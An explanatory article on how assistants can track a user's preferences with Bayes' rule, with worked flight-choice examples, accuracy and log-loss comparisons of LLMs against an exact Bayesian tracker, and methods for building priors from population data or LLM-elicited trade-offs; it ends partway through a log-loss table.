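# Bayesian Belief Tracking of User Preferences in Language Models

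## The problem of learning what a user wants from a few choices

Bayesian belief tracking is a way for a software assistant to learn a person's preferences from their behaviour. The software keeps a list of possible descriptions of what the person values, gives each one a probability, and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule every time the person makes a choice. Researchers used the idea in medical decision aids and spoken dialogue systems well before large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. It matters again because LLMs now shop and book travel for people they have almost no information about. The obvious alternative is to show the LLM the person's past choices and ask it to predict the next one.

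Suppose a new user asks a booking assistant for a flight. The first search returns flights A, B and C, and the user chooses A. A week later the user needs another flight, and the assistant has to recommend D, E or F.

| Search | Flight | Price | Duration | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A (chosen) | $200 | 5 hours | 0 |
| First | B | $300 | 8 hours | 1 |
| First | C | $450 | 10 hours | 2 |
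| Second | D | $150 | 13 hours | 2 |
| Second | E | $400 | 7 hours | 2 |
| Second | F | $500 | 8 hours | 1 |

Flight A was the cheapest, the quickest and the only nonstop, so a bargain hunter, someone in a hurry and someone who hates changing planes would all have chosen it. The assistant can't tell from this choice which of them the user is, but in the second search the bargain hunter wants D, the person in a hurry wants E, and the person who hates changing planes wants F.

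Flight A is an extreme case because it beats the other flights on everything, but ordinary choices leave the same kind of doubt. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its flight recommendation task with a user who chooses a $750 nonstop flight that takes under four and a half hours over a $100 flight that takes more than ten hours with two stops. Saving money is clearly not this user's top priority. But the user may have wanted a shorter flight, fewer stops, or even a more expensive ticket, which the task allows as a preference.

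### Utility and Bayes' rule

To choose between such explanations, a program needs them in a form that yields predictions. The usual device is utility, a number that stands for how much a person values an option. In the simplest version, utility is a weighted sum of the option's features:

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the features (price, duration, stops) and the w's are the weights the user puts on them. Each full set of weights is a candidate preference model, or one hypothesis about what the user values.

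Suppose a user has a weight of −1 on price, −0.5 on duration and 0 on stops. If price is scaled from 0 ($100) to 1 ($600) and duration from 0 (4 hours) to 1 (14 hours), flight D has a utility of −0.1 − 0.45 = −0.55, E has −0.75 and F has −1.0, so this user prefers D. A second user with the price and duration weights swapped prefers E, which has a utility of −0.6, compared with −0.8 for F and −0.95 for D. Both users would have preferred A in the first search.

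People do not always take the option with the highest utility, so many systems turn utilities into probabilities of choice. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, use the multinomial logit model, a standard tool in the study of consumer choice:

P(user picks D) = exp(U(D)) / [exp(U(D)) + exp(U(E)) + exp(U(F))]

For the first user above, this gives D a probability of only 41%. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises it to 87%. The user's favorite flight depends on the ratios between the weights, so scaling them all up leaves the favorite unchanged but makes the user pick it more reliably.

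A belief, in the sense used here, is a probability distribution over candidate preference models. Bayes' rule says how to revise it after a choice. Writing θ for one candidate preference model:

P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) × P(θ) / P(choice)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability of that candidate before the program takes the choice into account. P(choice | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a user with those preferences would make the choice the program observed. The left-hand side is the posterior, the candidate's probability afterwards. The divisor, P(choice), is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

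Suppose there are only three candidates: a user who cares only about price, one who cares only about duration and one who cares only about stops. Their prior probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, on the guess that bargain hunters are common. Each kind of user picks their favourite flight with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. The choice of A has a likelihood of 0.8 under all three candidates, so the posterior is the same as the prior. Now suppose the user picks E from the second search. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for price, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for duration and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for stops. Dividing each by their sum, 0.275, gives a posterior of 18%, 73% and 9%. This posterior becomes the prior for the third choice, and so on.

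The price candidate keeps a probability of 18% because a bargain hunter might occasionally take an expensive flight. How quickly that probability should fall depends on the 0.8 and the 0.1, which are made up for this example. A program that overstates how consistently people choose will raise the leading candidate's probability too quickly. The repeated multiplication also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed and that, given those preferences, each choice is independent of the others. If a user flies at short notice three times in a month because a parent is ill, those choices aren't independent, and the program will count one circumstance as three separate pieces of evidence that the user prefers speed.

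### A direct answer or an explicit tracker

An LLM can skip all of this through direct prediction, in which the developer puts the user's past choices into the prompt and the LLM predicts the next choice or gives a probability for each option. Any inference happens inside the network, so nobody has to list features or write down weights, and the method works for anything that people can describe in words. But the LLM may not learn much from the choices. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that LLMs without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. In the example above, that rule would recommend D regardless of the user's past choices. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, which used models that are now well behind the best, accuracy often stopped rising after a single observed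 choice.

The other design places a belief tracker around the LLM. The tracker is an ordinary program that stores the candidate preference models with their probabilities and does the multiplication that updates them. A fixed rule then computes a recommendation from those probabilities, which is called belief-based prediction. A developer can open the tracker and see that it currently gives 73% to "cares about duration", which is hard to do with the internal state of a neural network. However, somebody has to specify in advance which preferences are possible. That is easy for flights with a handful of features, but Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on shopping for real products, where they judged the space of preferences too large and too hard to formalise for an exact tracker. If the user's real preference is missing from the list, more evidence will not add it, and the probability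 will concentrate on whichever wrong candidate fits best.

Many recent systems are hybrids in which the tracker updates the beliefs about the user and the LLM does one or more of the other jobs. The most basic of these is turning a remark like "I can't face another layover" into evidence that the tracker can use. The LLM can also supply the prior. For instance, Arcanjo and colleagues ask an LLM how many Swiss francs a traveller of a given age and income would pay to save an hour, and convert the answer into weights before the traveller has made any choice.

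When the candidate preference models are sentences instead of lists of weights, there is no sum to compute, so the LLM has to help with the likelihood as well. *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tracks hypotheses such as a preference for concise implementation details over broad explanations. An LLM scores each reply the user could have picked under each hypothesis, and a fixed logit-type formula turns the scores into choice probabilities. The LLM also proposes the hypotheses, and it writes the final reply from a prompt that includes a summary of the belief. A filter first skips turns that carry no evidence, such as greetings and typos, and leaves the belief unchanged. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for an assistant that makes breakfast. The LLM is prompted to propose six "meaningfully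 diverse" candidate profiles of the user's tastes in food, and then scores how well each profile fits the conversation.

Each task moved into the LLM makes the system more flexible but weakens the guarantee that Bayes' rule provides. The multiplication is still exact, but the numbers being multiplied are the LLM's unverified estimates, so experiments are needed to test whether the result is better than a direct answer.

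### Accuracy, calibration and log-loss

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the user picks the option a predictor ranks first. It doesn't measure how confident the predictor was. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) defines a model as calibrated when its confidence equals its observed accuracy. For example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence should be correct. If fewer are, the model is overconfident.

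Suppose two programs each predict 100 choices among three flights, and each gets 70 right. The first always gives its predicted flight a probability of 0.70 and the other two 0.15 each. The second always gives its predicted flight 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. They are equally accurate, but the second is overconfident because the predictions it makes with 98% confidence are right only 70% of the time.

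Log-loss measures the difference. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the flight the user picked, averaged over all predictions. A lower score is better.

| Program | Accuracy | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its favourite 0.70 | 70% | 0.36 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| Gives its favourite 0.98 | 70% | 0.02 | 4.61 | 1.40 |

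A program that ignored the flights and gave each one a probability of one third would have a log-loss of 1.10. The overconfident program does worse, despite being right 70% of the time, because its 30 mistakes add so much to its log-loss. A similar gap appears in *Convergence-Aware Pareto Selection of Covariate Scaling Transformations for Markov Deterioration Hazard Models* (2026), a study of models that forecast how bridges deteriorate, where some ways of preparing the data tied on accuracy but differed in log-loss by a factor of about ten.

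Calibration alone would be a poor target, since the program that gives every flight a probability of one third can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Log-loss rewards a program both for being right and for giving probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she actually holds. Accuracy may be all that matters for an assistant that only puts one flight at the top of a list, but the probabilities also matter when it has to decide whether to buy a nonrefundable ticket or ask the user first.

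### Before language-model assistants

Flight booking was already a test case for preference learning in 1997, when Linden, Hanks and Lesh described their Automated Travel Assistant. The Bayesian treatment came soon after, in Chajewska, Koller and Parr's *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), which studied prenatal testing. The tests carry a risk of miscarriage, so the right decision depends on how a woman weighs that risk against the chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians often used one "universal" utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues instead treated each woman's utilities as unknown, with a prior estimated from earlier patients, and updated that prior as she answered questions. They had utility functions from 51 women, and repeatedly fitted the prior on four fifths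 of them and tested on the rest. With the looser of two stopping rules, the program needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, for a model with 108 possible outcomes. The average loss from stopping that early was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest loss was 0.28.

In that system, an answer ruled out every utility function that disagreed with it, so one mistaken answer could permanently exclude the patient's true utility function. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, allowed for wrong answers by giving each type of question an error rate, so that an answer makes some utility functions less probable without eliminating them. He also treated the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of making a sequence of decisions when the true state is hidden.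 Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, and the program uses its belief about that function to decide whether to ask another question or stop and make a recommendation.

Engineers of spoken dialogue systems adopted the same framework to cope with speech recognition errors. Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, built a tourist information system that held a belief about what the caller wanted, such as the type of venue, the area and the price range, and updated it after every utterance. Thirty-six people tried two versions of it and two conventional systems, with 108 dialogues for each. The belief-tracking versions found a suitable venue and gave all the requested details in 84% and 75% of dialogues, against 65% and 66% for the conventional ones. With samples of that size, the gap between 75% and 66% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between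 84% and 66% is less likely to be. In simulations, all the systems did equally well when recognition errors were rare, and the belief trackers did better than the others as errors became common.

Later work on dialogue state tracking gives reason to be cautious about Bayes' rule itself. Thomson and Young's tracker was generative. It modelled how a caller's goal produces the speech recogniser's output, then inferred the goal from that output. Discriminative trackers instead learn from labelled dialogues to map a conversation directly to a probability for each goal. *Machine Learning for Dialog State Tracking* (Henderson, 2015), a review, reports that discriminative methods outperformed both generative and rule-based ones. *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Raux and Henderson, 2016) counts the switch to discriminative methods among the field's three key advances. The newer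 trackers still produced a distribution over the user's goals, but they learned to do so from labelled dialogues, and an assistant lacks data of that kind when it meets a new user on a new task.

The flight task comes from Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. They paired up crowd workers and gave one of each pair a secret set of weights on eight flight features. That person described the flight they wanted from a set of three, and the partner had to work out the preferences well enough to book later flights unaided. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" identifies a flight, but it also suggests that the airline mattered more than the fare. Lin and colleagues built a model that updates a posterior over the weights using both the flight chosen and the wording. On new sets of three flights, it picked the right one 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for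 a version that used only the chosen flight. After only a few remarks, the wording was more useful, because a choice is consistent with every set of preferences that would have led to it. Over more rounds, the choices became as useful as the wording, because people kept mentioning the same few features while each new set of options revealed something about all of them.

Qiu and colleagues kept the flights and the weighted sums but removed the conversation, so their simulated users reveal only their choices. They also cut the number of flight features from eight to four, which leaves few enough candidate preference models for a program to update the probability of each one exactly.

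## Exact Bayesian updating over a fixed list of preference models

Qiu and colleagues use the exact update as an upper bound and measure how far LLMs fall short of it given the same evidence.

### The flight task

Qiu and colleagues describe each flight by its departure time, duration, number of stops and price, all scaled from 0 to 1. The number of stops can take three values and the other features eleven each, which makes 3,993 possible flights. Each simulated user has one weight per feature, taken from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 0.5 means a mild preference for expensive ones. Five possible weights on four features give 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 after excluding the user who is indifferent to everything. These combinations are both the simulated users and the tracker's candidate preference models, so the candidates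 always include the user's true weights.

A session lasts five rounds. In each round the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user wanted. The user's choice is the flight with the highest utility, with ties broken at random. The user says at the start that their preferences will stay the same, but never says what they are.

After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. They don't tell it whether its answers were right, and they don't add the test questions to the session's history. Each of the 624 users has three sessions, so a model's accuracy after a given round is based on about 187,000 recommendations. Random guessing would get 33% of them right.

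Many of these users have unusual preferences. Because the weights are symmetric, 250 of the 624 want cheap flights, 250 want expensive ones and 124 don't care about the price. An LLM that assumes people like cheap flights is making a sensible guess about real people, but here just as many users want the opposite. This helps to explain why an LLM might start near 33%, but not why it would stay there after seeing what the user chooses.

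### Updating by elimination

Write O for the three flights on offer, o* for the one the user chose and θ for a candidate preference model. The Bayesian Assistant's update is then:

P(θ | o*, O) = P(o* | θ, O) × P(θ) / P(o* | O)

This is Bayes' rule as before. The likelihood is all-or-nothing:

P(o* | θ, O) = 1 if o* has the highest utility in O under θ, and 0 otherwise

In most of the experiments, the starting belief gives each of the 624 candidates the same probability. Multiplying by 1 or 0 keeps a candidate or rules it out, so the remaining candidates stay equally probable. The belief is therefore a list of the candidates that the user's choices haven't ruled out. Chajewska and colleagues' program for prenatal testing treated its patients' answers in the same way.

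The Bayesian Assistant averages the weights of the surviving candidates and recommends the flight with the highest utility under that average. With 624 candidates and three flights, each round requires computing 1,872 utilities, which is trivial for a computer.

The order of the choices does not affect the final belief, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) shuffled the earlier rounds of the same task, and the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy in the fifth round was 81.1% with or without shuffling.

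### A worked update

A smaller version with two features and four candidates is easy to work out by hand. The letters A to D now stand for candidates, and the flights are X, Y and Z. Flight X is cheap and slow, with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9. Flight Y has a price of 0.6 and a duration of 0.3. Flight Z is expensive and fast, with a price of 0.9 and a duration of 0.1.

| Candidate | Weights (price, duration) | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z | Favourite |
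|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.90 | X |
| B | (0, −1) | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.10 | Z |
| C | (−1, −1) | −1.10 | −0.90 | −1.00 | Y |
| D | (−1, −0.5) | −0.65 | −0.75 | −0.95 | X |

Each candidate starts with a probability of ¼, and the user picks X. Under the all-or-nothing likelihood, A and D stay at ¼ because both rank X highest, and B and C drop to 0. The four values now sum to ½, and dividing each by ½ gives A and D a probability of ½ each.

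The alternative is a softmax likelihood, which allows for mistakes:

P(o* | θ, O) = exp(β × U(o*)) / Σ exp(β × U(o)), summing over the flights o in O

This is the logit formula from the previous section with an added sharpness parameter, β. A higher β means users pick their favourite more reliably. With β = 5, a user with C's preferences picks X with probability exp(−5.5) / [exp(−5.5) + exp(−4.5) + exp(−5)], or 0.186. For A, B and D the probabilities are 0.858, 0.013 and 0.547. Because the priors are equal, dividing each of these four likelihoods by their sum, 1.604, gives posterior probabilities of 0.535 for A, 0.008 for B, 0.116 for C and 0.341 for D.

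| Candidate | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 50 | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.345 | 0.535 | 0.502 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.148 | 0.008 | less than 0.00001 | 0 |
| C | 0.225 | 0.116 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| D | 0.282 | 0.341 | 0.498 | 0.5 |

As β grows, the softmax posterior approaches the all-or-nothing posterior. Lin and colleagues included a softmax in their model of how people choose flights, then set β to infinity because people in their task mostly described the best flight.

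At β = 5, the softmax probabilities also depend on how close the options are. X is clearly the best flight for A but only just the best for D, so the choice of X is stronger evidence for A. B and C both prefer another flight, but X is only 0.2 worse than the favourite for C, so a user with those preferences could easily choose it by mistake. X is 0.8 worse for B, whose probability falls almost to zero. The fixed 0.8 and 0.1 in the previous section's example treated every mistake as equally likely.

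### When a choice is a slip

Suppose the user has C's preferences but picked X after misreading the price. The all-or-nothing tracker has already set C's probability to 0. Zero times anything is zero, so no later choice can raise it.

Suppose that the same three flights come up on the user's next three trips, and the user picks Y every time. The all-or-nothing tracker fails on the first trip. Neither of the remaining models, A and D, ranks Y first, so both likelihoods are 0, the divisor P(o* | O) is also 0, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The programmer has to add a rule for this case, such as starting again from the prior. This failure is easy to notice, but if the next few sets had contained only flights on which C and D agree, the tracker would have become certain of D with no sign of a problem.

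With β = 5, the softmax tracker recovers. C's probability rises from 12% after the slip to 25%, 40% and then 53% as the Ys come in, ahead of D's 44%.

A higher sharpness increases the slip's initial effect. At β = 50, the probability of C falls to about one in 44,000, and the tracker is almost certain of something false. But later choices also count for more, and three choices of Y would raise C to 99%. The tracker can recover at any finite sharpness, though a very sharp one will switch abruptly between confident beliefs if the user slips often.

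The softmax slows learning when the user never makes mistakes. A perfectly consistent user with C's preferences would not have picked X, so the tracker could have ruled C out instead of leaving it at 12%. The simulated users in the flight task are perfectly consistent, so the all-or-nothing likelihood is exactly right for them, but it's a bad assumption for real people. When Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced one of the user's choices with a random one, the Bayesian Assistant's accuracy in the fifth round fell from 81% to 68%, and with three random choices it fell to 42%. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a random choice carries no information about the user. But a tracker that allows for mistakes can at least give less weight to a choice that doesn't fit with the others.

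Other kinds of feedback change only the likelihood in the update. *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback* (2026) uses the softmax for comparisons of two items, a bell curve for scores, and a logistic curve for pass-or-fail judgments.

### Comparison with direct prediction

Qiu and colleagues tested direct prediction with the open models Gemma 2 (Google), Llama 3 (Meta) and Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba), and with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. They also recruited people to play the assistant. The open models' sizes below are in billions of parameters.

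| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

The Bayesian Assistant gains 23 percentage points from the last four choices, while the three smallest models gain two at most and finish at 37% or 38%, barely better than guessing. "Plateau" fairly describes these models and GPT-4.1 Mini, but less so Llama 3 70B, which gains 13 points. Llama 3 70B still needs five choices to reach the accuracy that the Bayesian Assistant has after one.

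Five rounds don't always give the Bayesian Assistant enough information to identify the user, because five choices among three flights have only 3⁵ = 243 possible outcomes and there are 624 possible users. This keeps its accuracy well below 100%. It still reaches 81% because the remaining candidates tend to predict the same choices for most new flights.

The Bayesian Assistant has the complete list of possible users, the correct prior and the correct likelihood. The LLM is asked to work out the user's preferences, but its prompt doesn't mention that utility is a weighted sum or that some users might want a longer flight. The gap of 30 or 40 points therefore measures how far an LLM falls short of a program with the exact rules of the task built in, which an assistant for real travellers wouldn't have either.

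The human results suggest how hard the task is without exact Bayesian updating. Fifteen people played the assistant for each of 48 simulated users, 720 people in all, and Qiu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an easy final round. The comparison with the models is rough because the researchers scored people's recommendations on the flights in front of them rather than on the 100 new sets. Each person's last recommendation was therefore based on four earlier choices instead of five.

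One session shows how people go wrong. The user mainly wanted to leave early, but the first two flights they chose were also the cheapest on offer. In the third round, 60% of participants recommended the cheapest flight, which left at 10 p.m., but the user wanted the 6 a.m. flight, which cost $90 more. After two choices, it was reasonable to guess that the user mainly wanted a low price.

Qiu and colleagues then used Gemma 2 9B to test simple explanations for the LLMs' poor performance. The model scored 36% when given the features as plain numbers, which should have helped if it had trouble reading times and prices. It was still at 37% after 30 rounds, though more evidence should have helped if it was learning slowly. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering, brought it to 39%. It scored only 38% even with the Bayesian Assistant's own belief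 written into the prompt, so at least part of the problem was in applying preferences, not just inferring them.

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025. The plateau first appeared in a 2024 workshop paper by the same group, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, which tested only Gemma 2. Models trained to reason at length do much better at similar tasks. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) used a game in which players gather evidence to find a biased button. Increasing the evidence from two rounds to fifteen raised the success rate by 29 percentage points more with extended reasoning than with chain-of-thought prompting. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models came close to the exact posterior. However, the best of 25 models scored only 52.8% on *HorizonBench* (2026),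 where users' preferences change over time. The figures in the table are therefore good evidence about small models without special training, but weak evidence about current models.

### What a fixed list can't do

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of features. With five possible weights per feature, the eight features in Lin and colleagues' version of the task give 390,624 candidates. A computer can still calculate the roughly 1.2 million utilities this requires per choice. Twenty features would give 95 trillion candidates, making exact updating infeasible. Extra features also require more evidence, because each choice still has only three possible outcomes. Qiu and colleagues varied the number of features from two to eight and note that the task gets harder even for the Bayesian Assistant.

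A tracker can save space by storing a separate belief about each feature. Eight features then need only 40 probabilities, but the tracker loses the correlations between features. Suppose a user pays extra for a fast nonstop flight, and the tracker gives 50% to "cares only about duration" and 50% to "cares only about stops". Separate beliefs would record a 50% chance that duration matters and a 50% chance that stops matter. Treating the two as independent implies a 25% chance that neither matters, which the user's choice has already ruled out. Qiu and colleagues accept this loss when they ask an LLM for its beliefs one feature at a time, and they call the independence assumption "quite strong".

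Some of the 624 candidates are also duplicates. A user with a weight of −1 on every feature always chooses the same flight as a user with −0.5 on every feature, because the ratios between the weights are the same. The list contains 80 such pairs, so only 544 of the preference models are distinct, and no evidence can distinguish the two members of a pair. A prior that is uniform over the list therefore counts 80 of the distinct models twice.

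A softmax likelihood can separate users whose weights differ only in scale, since smaller weights then mean a less reliable user. In the worked example with β = 5, a user with weights of (−1, −1) picks flight Y 51% of the time, and a user with (−0.5, −0.5) picks it 42% of the time. But doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the tracker can estimate a user's reliability only if the developer fixes β first.

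The most serious problem is a preference that isn't on the list. A user might care three times as much about price as about duration, with weights of −1 and −⅓. The list includes equal weights, a ratio of two to one, and no interest in one of the features, but not three to one. This user would prefer a flight at (0.2, 0.9) to one at (0.6, 0), and a flight at (0.4, 0.2) to one at (0.3, 0.9). Both choices follow from the user's preferences, but no pair of weights on the list is consistent with both, so the all-or-nothing tracker would eliminate every candidate.

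A softmax tracker would work reasonably well for this user. It would split most of its probability between nearby candidates, such as A and D in the worked example, and the average of their weights would be close to the user's true weights. A longer list with finer steps would also help.

Neither remedy works if the user prefers a value in the middle of a feature's range. Departure times in the flight task run from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and a single weight can only represent a preference for earlier or later flights. Suppose a user who likes to leave in the middle of the day chooses from three flights that are identical except that they leave at 6 a.m., 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. No candidate with a nonzero weight on departure time ranks the 2 p.m. flight first. Each time the user picks that flight, more probability therefore moves to the candidates with zero weight, which represent users who don't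 care when they leave. Averaging the candidates doesn't help, because an average of linear functions is also linear. A developer could fix this by adding a feature for the distance from 2 p.m., but only after realising that some travellers prefer to leave around then.

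## Where the starting belief comes from

The uniform prior was right for Qiu and colleagues' task because they had created equal numbers of users who like high and low prices. Real travellers mostly want to pay less, and a tracker with a uniform prior has to learn this again for every new user. At cold start, before the user has made any choice, the posterior equals the prior, so the first recommendation depends entirely on the prior.

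A developer can start the tracker with no information, estimate a prior from earlier users' choices, or ask an LLM what people tend to want. Data from earlier users usually gives the best prior, but a new product has none.

### A prior with no information

When the weights can take any value, there is no list of candidates to share the probability equally. The usual substitute is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero:

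β ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here β is the user's set of weights, which consumer choice researchers call coefficients. σ is the width of the bell curve, and I means that every coefficient's curve has the same width and that each coefficient varies independently of the others. Under this prior, a user is as likely to enjoy a long journey as to dislike one.

This seemingly neutral prior leads to odd predictions. For example, three tickets might have scaled prices of −1, 0 and 1, and the user's price coefficient might be equally likely to be −1 or 1. The logit formula gives the cheap, middle and expensive tickets probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% if the coefficient is −1, and the reverse if it is 1. The averages are 38%, 24% and 38%, so the tracker gives the middle ticket the lowest probability before it has any information about the user. When Arcanjo and colleagues tried such a prior on a survey of Swiss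 travellers, it predicted 25.8% of their choices correctly, while random guessing would have got 35% right.

### Other users' choices

The standard way to learn from earlier users is a hierarchical Bayes model. It assumes that each person's coefficients come from a population with mean μ and covariance Σ, and estimates both from everyone's choices at once. The belief about a new user then starts as N(μ, Σ). The mean describes a typical user, and the covariance describes how much people differ and which preferences go together. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use such correlations to plan questions. In their example, users who want detailed explanations often value worked examples too.

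As the user makes choices, the estimate moves away from the population mean. For a single coefficient, the calculation is roughly:

estimate = w × (value suggested by the user's own choices) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation across people, and s is the standard error of the value suggested by the user's own choices. Suppose people would pay 30 Swiss francs on average to save an hour of travel, with a standard deviation of 10. A new user's first few choices suggest 60 francs, with a standard error of 20. Then w is 100/500, or 0.2, and the estimate is 36 francs. If later choices still suggest 60 francs but reduce the standard error to 5, w rises to 0.8 and the estimate rises to 54 francs.

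Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) argues that every method for estimating individual preferences from sparse data uses some form of it. The pull is stronger when the model assumes people are alike, and it weakens as the user's own data accumulate, as *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) explains.

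Chajewska and colleagues also drew their prior for prenatal testing from earlier patients. This approach works only if the earlier users faced a comparable task with compatible features.

### Asking a language model for trade-offs

An LLM's training data contain a great deal about what people pay for and put up with. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) turn an LLM's knowledge into a prior by asking it directly for a predictive model's coefficients. They word the request in 100 different ways, and each time the LLM gives a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient. The prior for each coefficient is a mixture of the 100 resulting bell curves. They built the method mainly for medical prediction, where labelled data are scarce. In a study of urinary tract infections in people with dementia, a model with an LLM's prior needed about 15 labelled examples to match the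 best accuracy of the same model with an uninformative prior, and it reached that accuracy 220 days earlier in the study.

Asking an LLM for coefficients is less natural for models of choice, because utility has no units. People write about what commuters would pay for a faster train journey far more often than they publish the coefficient on travel time. In their Agentic-Priors method, Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask the LLM for trade-offs in money and convert its answers into coefficients outside the LLM.

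Suppose the LLM answers that a certain commuter would pay 45 francs to save an hour. The method fixes the cost coefficient at −1 per franc, so the time coefficient is −45/60, or −0.75 per minute. It then rescales both coefficients by how much the options typically differ:

time coefficient = −(value of an hour / 60) × (standard deviation of travel times / standard deviation of fares)

If the standard deviation is 60 minutes for travel times and 30 francs for fares (made-up figures), the time coefficient becomes −0.75 × 60/30 = −1.5, and the cost coefficient stays at −1. An extra hour now lowers utility by 1.5 and an extra 30 francs lowers it by 1, so an hour is still worth 45 francs.

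These two numbers become the centre of a Gaussian with a width of 1 for every coefficient. Suppose the commuter must choose between a fast train and a slow one that takes an hour longer and costs 30 francs less. At the centre of the prior, the fast train's utility is 0.5 higher, which gives it a 62% probability of being chosen. Averaging over the whole Gaussian lowers this to 59%.

If the commuter takes the slow train, Bayes' rule moves the most probable coefficients to about −1.08 for time and −1.42 for cost. The estimated value of an hour is now about 23 francs, half the LLM's estimate. With a width of 1, a single surprising choice can move the tracker this far from the LLM's estimate.

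The same conversion works for any preference that can be expressed in dollars, such as how much more a driver would pay for a hybrid car. For preferences that can't sensibly be priced, the LLM rates each feature from −100 to 100.

### Results at cold start

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven existing datasets. Six are surveys of hypothetical choices, and the seventh records real trips in London. They held out 100 users from each dataset. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model run with its reasoning mode off, received a short profile of each user, with details such as age, income and the purpose of the trip, and answered once per user. The researchers chose the width of 1 using a separate group of Swiss travellers and kept it for every dataset.

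The table gives accuracy in percent before the user has made any choice. In "Direct prediction", the same LLM received the same profile and gave a probability for each option. "Other users" is a hierarchical Bayes model that uses the profiles and data from everyone outside the test group. The AutoElicit column shows the version without profiles.

| Dataset | No information | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors | Direct prediction | Other users |
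|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 22.9 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 41.1 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 27.3 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 66.1 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

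Agentic-Priors beats the uninformed prior on every dataset, by between 5 points (electric cars) and 40 points (London). The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, are somewhat inflated because the uninformed prior did worse than chance there. Measured against random guessing, they would be about 28 and 37 points, which is still large for a method that has seen no choices.

Agentic-Priors is significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on three datasets (London, electric cars and beer) and significantly less accurate on the Swiss data. The other three comparisons are inconclusive. AutoElicit was at a disadvantage because it was designed for other kinds of model. It doesn't prompt the LLM for intercepts, which in a travel model represent a preference for one mode of transport when time and cost are equal. Adding the user's profile doubled AutoElicit's accuracy in London to 45.7%, which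 is still 16 points below that of Agentic-Priors.

Log-loss is less encouraging:

| Dataset | No information | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors | Direct prediction | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 1.092 | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.956 | 0.725 |
| London trips | 1.405 | 1.583 | 1.128 | 1.392 | 0.625 |
| New cars, US | 1.101 | 1.220 | 0.989 | 1.079 | 0.789 |
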